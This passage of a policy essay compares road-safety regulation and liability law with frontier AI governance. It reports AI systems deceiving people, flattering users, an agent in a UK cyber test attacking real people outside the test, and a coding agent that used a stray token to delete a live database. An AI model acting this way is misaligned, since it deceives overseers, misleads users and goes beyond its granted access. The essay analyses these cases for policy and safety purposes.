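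A user's breach of the terms of use could still reduce what the family receives. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a case about a driver thrown from his car when a door opened in a crash, the California Supreme Court decided that juries may lower damages for a user's own fault even in claims about defective products. But California generally does not let makers of consumer products use a contract to escape liability for injuries. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's terms are therefore more useful as evidence about Raine's conduct than as a complete defence.

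Courts have usually applied product liability to physical things and treated words as speech. Whether a chatbot app counts as a product came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

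The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design causes harm through the words it produces. Leaving out an age check is clearly a design choice. It is less clear whether training a model to be agreeable is one too, but OpenAI was able to undo the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which suggests that it can be.

Like Larsen's first appeal, Judge Conway's ruling decided only that the claims could proceed. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Causation is also hard for families to prove. A crash investigator can often show how a steering column injured a driver, but a jury in a suicide case has to separate the chatbot's influence from illness and everything else in the person's life.

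### Deciding not to release a model

Companies also hold back models without being ordered to. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

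Unlike with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI had tests for this problem and acted on the results before release. Few American rules would have required it to. If the standards that GPT-6.1 failed were part of OpenAI's published framework, releasing the model could have violated SB 53. Otherwise the decision was entirely the company's, and outsiders cannot check how close the model came to passing.

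The largest developers write such thresholds into policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, required safeguards before release once a model could significantly help people cause severe harm, such as by making biological weapons. But the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Time reported that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to stop training models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports. SB 53 makes large developers publish and explain important changes like these, but it doesn't stop them from lowering a standard, whereas car makers must meet the federal brake standard whatever their competitors do.

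### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside researchers work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, and to publish reasoned conclusions where Anthropic cannot publish the evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

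Earlier reviews had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, although it did neither. They worked only from Anthropic's own report.

Even a review of documents can be useful. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Among other things, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

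Even when a developer gives outside assessors deeper access, readers may not see the most informative evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still report the removal, list the kinds of evidence missing and disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

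OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

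Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce's staff six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI has to approve the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

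Its agreement also prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI has not released. These may be the company's most capable models, and employees may already be using them for important work. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm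 something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

Goodfire's role is different again, because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

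An evaluator in these arrangements can publish a warning, but the company still decides whether to release the model and can end or renegotiate the evaluator's access. Evaluators can examine a model while the company is still training it, which is an advantage over vehicle inspectors, who mostly see cars already on sale.

### How the powers compare with vehicle regulation

| Power | Cars in the United States | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
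|---|---|---|---|
| Required standards | Cars must pass set performance tests | Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce serious risks, with no set pass mark | Developers write their own framework and must follow it |
| Recall | NHTSA can order a recall, and the maker repairs the cars free | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
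| Defect investigation | NHTSA tests cars, studies complaints and investigates suspected defects | The AI Office can demand documents and access to models | The attorney general can sue, but no agency has a duty to test models |
| Incident data | NHTSA records every fatal crash | Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office | Developers report critical incidents, and the state publishes anonymised totals from 2027 |

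The EU AI Office's powers look most like NHTSA's, but the Office has no equivalent of the US federal limit on how far a steering column may move back in a crash, which an inspector can measure on any car. No regulator has set a comparable limit on how often a model may deceive its user, so the Office would have to argue case by case that a developer had done too little. A developer can therefore comply with the AI Act and still leave its customers unsure how safe the model is.

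California has no power to recall a model. If OpenAI had decided to keep the flattering version of GPT-4o, SB 53 would not have let the state order the company to withdraw it.

Incident data may be the most useful thing that vehicle regulators have and AI regulators lack. Without crash records, Kahane could not have estimated how many lives seat belts saved, and NHTSA could not have investigated Autopilot as it did. Nobody collects similar records of deaths and injuries involving chatbots. OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal conversations voluntarily.

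California's new reports will not fill the gap, since they cover only critical incidents. McGuireWoods notes that the yearly summaries will be aggregated and anonymised, so readers could not use them to compare how much harm different companies' models cause. The European reports cover incidents that cause even one death, so they could be more useful if the AI Office publishes enough of them and developers disclose how much people use each model.

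## Which road safety lessons apply to frontier AI, and which do not?

People who want AI developers, rather than users, to answer for safety often borrow their case from the history of cars, as Easterly did for software. The case rests on six claims, and each has to be true of AI as well as of roads:

1. Users make predictable mistakes.
2. Instruction does little to change what they do.
3. A few designers can change conditions for everyone.
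4. Most users mean no harm.
5. Harm happens often enough to count.
6. Designers know the limit they have to design for.

Campaign groups and legal scholars have argued some of these points about AI directly. The rest are inferred from the behavior of drivers and office workers, and nobody has tested them on frontier AI. The argument is strong for ordinary mistakes but much weaker for catastrophes, which many people fear most from frontier AI.

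### Mistakes a developer can foresee

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, put AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It tested general chatbots that patients and health workers use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but not ones designed for health. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* quotes ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, as saying that when something seems helpful and definitive, "people begin to rely on it without question". Developers can expect this reliance, just as car makers can expect some drivers to fall asleep.

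*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for this kind of mistake in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that readers could check the summaries and generally knew not to trust AI blindly, much as the Eighth Circuit had refused to excuse General Motors on the ground that drivers cause collisions. Schneier, a security expert, adds that tests found mistakes in about 10 per cent of the summaries. With more than 5 trillion searches a year, that comes to about 16,000 wrong summaries a second. He assumes a summary for every search, so the real number is lower, but even 1,600 a second would be too many to rely on users to catch.

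Cars are easier to design for than chatbots in one respect, because a car has one purpose and engineers can list the main ways people crash it. People ask chatbots about almost anything, so developers can predict what kinds of mistakes users will make more easily than which subjects those mistakes will concern. Users might believe a fluent answer, for example, or leave out an important detail.

Users are also unable to catch some mistakes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical about using liability to make AI safer, but questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear all the risk.

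### Teaching people and training models

The claim about instruction has less evidence for AI than for cars because the trials on AI users were so short. The results so far resemble those for drivers and for office workers who receive phishing emails, so a course or a warning probably wouldn't prevent most mistakes. A good trial could overturn this forecast.

None of these trials, including DeKalb, bears on whether developers can train models to behave well. A developer trains the model as well as building the product around it, so when the model acts on its own, the developer has in effect trained the driver. A driving course adds a few dozen hours to about seventeen years of habits, and the teenager then decides how to drive. Training, by contrast, gives a model nearly all of its behaviour, and the company can copy the result to every user within days.

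The record of driver education doesn't show whether AI models can be trained to behave safely. The evidence has to come from tests on models, and it is mixed. OpenAI's training made GPT-4o flatter its users, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's own alignment standards even after training.

### How much do developers control?

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants the law to treat AI as a product. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because they alone control the design, yet they face the least accountability. In a companion proposal, the institute (2026) adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can hardly test or fix the model.

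OpenAI's quick reversal of the GPT-4o update supports the claim about control, but calling that control "exclusive" goes too far. A deployer writes instructions for the model, connects it to other software and decides what it may do without supervision. Some companies also modify a model before selling a product based on it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that policymakers clarify how tort law, the law of civil wrongs, applies to such companies, or give them voluntary guidance.

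Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for making developers pay for the harm their AI causes. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people other than the developer, so the developer has too little reason to reduce it. Governments can tax some activities that harm others, such as carbon emissions, but nobody can measure how much risk a particular AI model adds. Weil therefore prefers to make companies pay once a court can trace harm to them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that companies expecting to pay will test for risks before release.

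In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says he thinks ordinary negligence law is too narrow to deal with AI risk. If someone driving a large SUV runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It doesn't ask whether the driver needed such a large vehicle, even though vehicles with high bonnets are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it was reasonable to release the model at all.

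Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, another legal scholar, has written a qualified defence of negligence liability for AI models. He and two co-authors also see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil replies that regulators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that rules make companies adopt known precautions without giving them a reason to look for new ones.

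His second point is good, but the first would have applied to cars in 1966. Car makers knew far more about cars than the government did, and the federal standards still saved many lives. Americans also kept the right to sue, so the road record does not show that either regulation or lawsuits work better.

Proposals for developer liability do not always go as far as Vision Zero, which requires designers to take further action when users fail. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which Weil supported, would have made developers liable for harm to people who were not using the AI system, except when the user was negligent or intended the harm. That exception fits the older idea, rejected in *Larsen*, that a careless driver absolves the car maker. It would also excuse developers in many cases that better design could have prevented.

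The same bill excused developers whose system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists a similar defence in a 2026 bill that a committee held for further study in March. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over mass harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally.

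### A mistake and a crime in Haddon's matrix

Most AI users, like most drivers, surely mean no harm, but this matters less for AI because a single user can reach so many people. A driver who wants to kill can only hit people near the car, while one criminal with an AI model can write to a million strangers. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had bad intentions, that would be 8,000 people.

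Haddon's matrix shows how the options change. Suppose a man with flu asks a chatbot whether he can take more paracetamol tablets, and forgets to mention that his cold remedy also contains paracetamol. The chatbot's answer would be right if he were taking only the tablets, but over several days he takes enough paracetamol to damage his liver. The measures in the table are examples, and most have not been tested in trials.

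| Phase | The user | The model and product | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he takes too much | He reads both labels | The chatbot asks what else he is taking | The cold remedy names paracetamol in large type on the front |
| While he is taking too much | He adds up the day's total | The chatbot warns him when he mentions the cold remedy in a later question | Shops sell small packs, so he runs out sooner |
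| Afterwards | He goes to hospital even though he feels well | The chatbot treats his question about nausea as urgent | Doctors give him the antidote and report the case to the developer |

The man would welcome every measure in the table. The middle column is particularly promising because a developer can add a follow-up question for every user at once, and nobody has to remember anything.

Now suppose a criminal uses a model to write thousands of personal emails, each of which leads to a fake login page.

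| Phase | The criminal | The model and product | The targets and their surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emails arrive | Fear of prosecution puts him off | The developer notices a suspicious pattern of requests and suspends the account | Scanners and lists of known fake addresses block the messages |
| When someone clicks | Nothing, since he wants the click | Nothing, since the email has left the developer's system | A password manager will not fill in the password on the fake page |
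| Afterwards | Police arrest him, if they can reach him | The developer finds the account in its records and closes it | Staff report the email, and the security team deletes the other copies |

In this case the user is an opponent, and two of the cells are empty. A developer can still do something before and after the attack, but most of the useful measures are up to employers, email providers and the police. In a rough parallel, cities protect crowds from drivers who use cars as weapons mainly by installing bollards, not by changing cars.

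How well a company can protect people from misuse also depends on what other companies do. Suppose five companies share the market for chatbots equally. If four of them start asking the man with flu what else he is taking, about four-fifths of these overdoses could stop. But if the same four refuse to write phishing emails, criminals can move to the fifth. Some won't bother, but a developer cannot count on preventing misuse by improving only its own product.

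Liability can have odd effects here too. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarises an economic model by Joshua Gans, in which a company sells the same AI service to ordinary customers, attackers and defenders. Liability raises the price for all of them, so attackers and defenders both spend less effort. Attacks succeed as often as before, but less effort is wasted. The higher price also drives away some ordinary customers, and targets who expect compensation defend themselves less, which makes attacks more profitable. Gans concludes that liability can make society better off while increasing harm. This is a theoretical result, not evidence about actual attacks. Car makers have never had to consider it, because ordinary crashes involve no attacker who gains when drivers take less care.

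### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against concentrating on developers. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, they point out that a phishing email looks just like an ordinary email about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page or attachment it leads to, which the model never sees. To refuse phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons, since most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions.

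They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside models, where attackers use the models' output. The second matrix fits this conclusion well.

The essay is mostly about misuse, however. Narayanan and Kapoor say it makes sense to study the model when people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. They also think models should refuse some requests in any context, such as those for child sexual abuse material. Their argument is therefore compatible with making a developer responsible in the case of the man with flu.

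*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply written soon afterwards, accepts many of the original argument's points but rejects the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. Some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and choosing between them takes judgement. Haddon would probably have agreed, since his matrix does not favour any column.

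AI agents have also weakened the argument since Narayanan and Kapoor made it in 2024. If a criminal asks one agent to write the emails, build the fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent handles the malicious part as well as the innocent one. The developer then has much more evidence of misuse to draw on when it trains the model to refuse. A careful criminal can still split the work between several accounts or models.

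Some people would go further and regulate uses instead of models, for which traditional safety engineering offers a strong precedent. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers judge a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety, while "upstream" work on frontier models covers questions such as whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also criticises the upstream approach, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, which treats safety as a matter of whole systems and organisations.

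Regulating uses of AI has advantages. A medicines regulator already knows what an overdose does and can judge a health chatbot by how often it leads to one, whatever model runs it. A company that uses AI to write birthday cards would face few rules. Narayanan and Kapoor add that policymakers who wanted to regulate models had no meaningful basis for choosing a threshold of computing power and settled rather arbitrarily on 10²⁶ operations.

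But a hospital that finds a fault in a chatbot usually can't repair the underlying model, and criminals who use AI for phishing will not apply for a licence. A developer may also have a dangerous model before anyone has a use for it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposals modelled on product safety overlook the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. His objection applies to rules for uses at least as strongly as to rules for products on sale. On the roads, governments regulate both products and their use, by setting vehicle standards, licensing drivers and posting speed limits.

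### The other system designers

Vision Zero can also support the people who want to regulate uses of AI. Its system designers include road agencies, police and legislators as well as car makers. *Enhancing Prediction and Analysis of UK Road Traffic Accident Severity Using AI* (2023) lists the five parts of the Safe System approach as safe roads, safe speeds, safe vehicles, safe road users and care after a crash. Car makers are mainly responsible for one of these, safe vehicles. The analogy therefore implies that deployers and governments should have a large share of the work, and several of the best ideas in the two matrices fall to them.

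Schneier argues that deployers should answer for their AI agents as they would for employees. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount, and the airline told a court that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The court sided with the passenger. If the law accepted this argument, Schneier says, companies would have a reason to replace staff with AI because nobody would be liable for its mistakes.

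None of this reduces what developers owe, because duties to prevent future harm do not have to add up to 100 per cent. Even if a hospital should connect its chatbot to patients' medication records, the developer should still train the model to ask about other medicines. But when many designers are responsible, each may wait for the others to act. Under a legal principle for such cases, whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this principle when they propose that everyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse.

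The developer can often most easily prevent mistakes that the model makes everywhere. The deployer can usually more easily prevent mistakes caused by one company's setup, and banks, email providers and governments can often do the most about crime. This division is an inference from the two examples here, and other examples could suggest a different one.

### Models that nobody can recall

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers a model has learned, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and change it. Even the slow Takata recall got most of the dangerous airbags off the road. These developers cannot recall a faulty model in the same way. They can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but they cannot force anyone to delete the old one, and criminals will keep whichever version suits them.

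The lesson that developers can fix a product for everyone at once therefore does not apply. Making the model safe before release becomes more important, as it was for cars before software updates, and protections outside the model become even more important.

Liability covers only some of the harm from open-weight models. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a weapon. But if the release helped rival companies catch up, the leading developers hurried in response, and one of their systems then hurt someone, nobody could sue the original developer for that. Weil concludes that governments may need to regulate open releases directly.

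Narayanan and Kapoor think people exaggerate the difference between open and closed models. They focus on how much risk a release adds to what people can already do. In 2024, they found that it added little for automated searches for software flaws but a lot for sexual images made without consent. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the finding about software flaws needs updating. Narayanan and Kapoor think closed models may have one advantage, because the company can search its records for people who have misused them.

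### Harm that is too rare to count

Ordinary harm from AI is probably frequent enough to study the way road safety researchers studied crashes, but nobody counts it properly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses an AI model to sort reports from a public database into 13 kinds of harm and five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale leaves out harm that builds up over many small events. Members of the public and experts choose what to report, and a rise in the total could mean more harm, more use of AI or more reports. A road agency would have the same difficulty interpreting its crash reports if it had no count of deaths or miles driven.

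Insurers want better figures because they need them to set prices. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophes.

We can learn little about the risk of rare disasters from a good safety record. Suppose every new AI system had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. There would still be about an 82 per cent chance that a hundred systems caused none. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk per system was below 0.2 per cent, we would need about 1,500 systems without a catastrophe, all about equally dangerous. New models are more capable than old ones, so we cannot simply add their records together.

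Road safety also improved by correcting mistakes. Airbags killed some of the people they were supposed to protect, so Congress and NHTSA changed the tests. Those deaths were tragic, but the country survived to learn from them. Waiting for deaths before improving a product is already hard to defend for cars, and it is indefensible when a disaster could kill millions.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and a hundred of them suffer 100,000 dollars of harm each. Ordinary damages come to 10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is 2 billion, which the jury divides among the victims as punitive damages of 20 million each. Without these damages, the company would have no financial reason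 to worry about a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

This has two serious problems. The punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the ordinary damages, whereas critics of the verdict against Tesla want a limit of three times. Weil accepts that courts resist such multiples and usually require malice or recklessness, and that courts or legislatures would have to change the rules. The size of the award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the probability were 0.02 per cent, the award would be 200 million dollars instead of 2 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such a guess, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is true, but a guess that is good enough for setting a research budget may still be a poor basis for an award of 2 billion dollars.

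The plan also depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the most that anyone can insure. If the insurable limit were 10 billion dollars, they could cover 10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover only 100 billion, far short of the trillion in his example. He would also make developers buy more liability insurance the more dangerous a model's abilities could be, so that they pay before anything goes wrong. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may have to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

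### No 30 km/h for AI

Tingvall and his colleagues could say that cars should go no faster than 30 km/h among pedestrians because they knew roughly what a human body can survive. People's bodies have not changed, so the figure is as useful now as it was in the 1990s, and engineers can measure whether a car or a street meets it.

For most AI harms, there is no established figure for how much people can tolerate. Nobody knows how much flattery a person can take before it distorts their judgement, or how often a model can deceive its users before they are seriously worse off. Weil thinks no regulator could write rules that would make highly capable AI safe, short of banning models above some level of ability. Computing power thresholds do not supply the missing figure, because they measure the computation used to train a model rather than the harm people can tolerate. They are better understood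 as a way to decide which companies have to run tests, as a weight limit decides who needs a lorry licence.

For some harms, designers know how much the person or system exposed can withstand. Doctors know how much paracetamol a liver can tolerate. A bank can work out how much money it could afford to lose in an hour and block transfers above that amount, whoever or whatever ordered them. Such protections resemble the cable barrier between lanes on Swedish roads, which works whatever made the driver drift. Safeguards outside the AI model may therefore be the most promising place to copy road engineers directly, though they do not help much against an entirely new kind of disaster.

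### When the software is the driver

Haddon's road barriers worked against objects that obey physics. A car sliding towards a cable does not look for a gap, but an AI agent can try another way when something stops it, which is one of the reasons it is useful.

In a July 2026 cybersecurity test run with open internet access and some safety filters off, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people outside the test, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's account published in October (AISI, 2026) says that no real harm resulted, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in replays, one of the models often attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

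If a driver knows the rules of the road and still breaks them, the usual remedies are policing and better roads. If an AI agent knows its rules and still breaks them, the developer can also change the agent itself, and has to when no user ordered the violation. The debate over whether to blame users or protect them is of little help in such cases.

Agents cause trouble in ordinary work too. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, a coding agent there hit a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa thinks that calling such an agent "rogue" describes the event without explaining how the software got the power to do it.

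American law has not settled who is liable when AI causes harm. The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that act on their own. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make companies liable for what their systems do. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

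*Acting with AI* (2026) would make liability depend on how a person and an AI system worked together. If the person used the system purely as a tool, ordinary product rules would apply. If they planned the work together, or the system drifted from what the person wanted, a court would check the record for who decided what. When no such record exists, strict liability is better for victims.

The British law on self-driving cars, which makes one company answer for how the software drives, may be a better precedent for agents than the car standards of 1966. A government could ask developers or deployers to take the same responsibility for agents that work unsupervised. Deciding where an agent is allowed to operate would be harder than it is for a car. Waymo's taxis stay within set places and conditions, but an agent can reach any system its passwords and tokens give it access to.

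Someone still has to issue those tokens. If the PocketOS token had allowed the agent to read files but not delete them, the database would have survived regardless of how the agent was trained or how careless the staff had been in leaving the token in a file.
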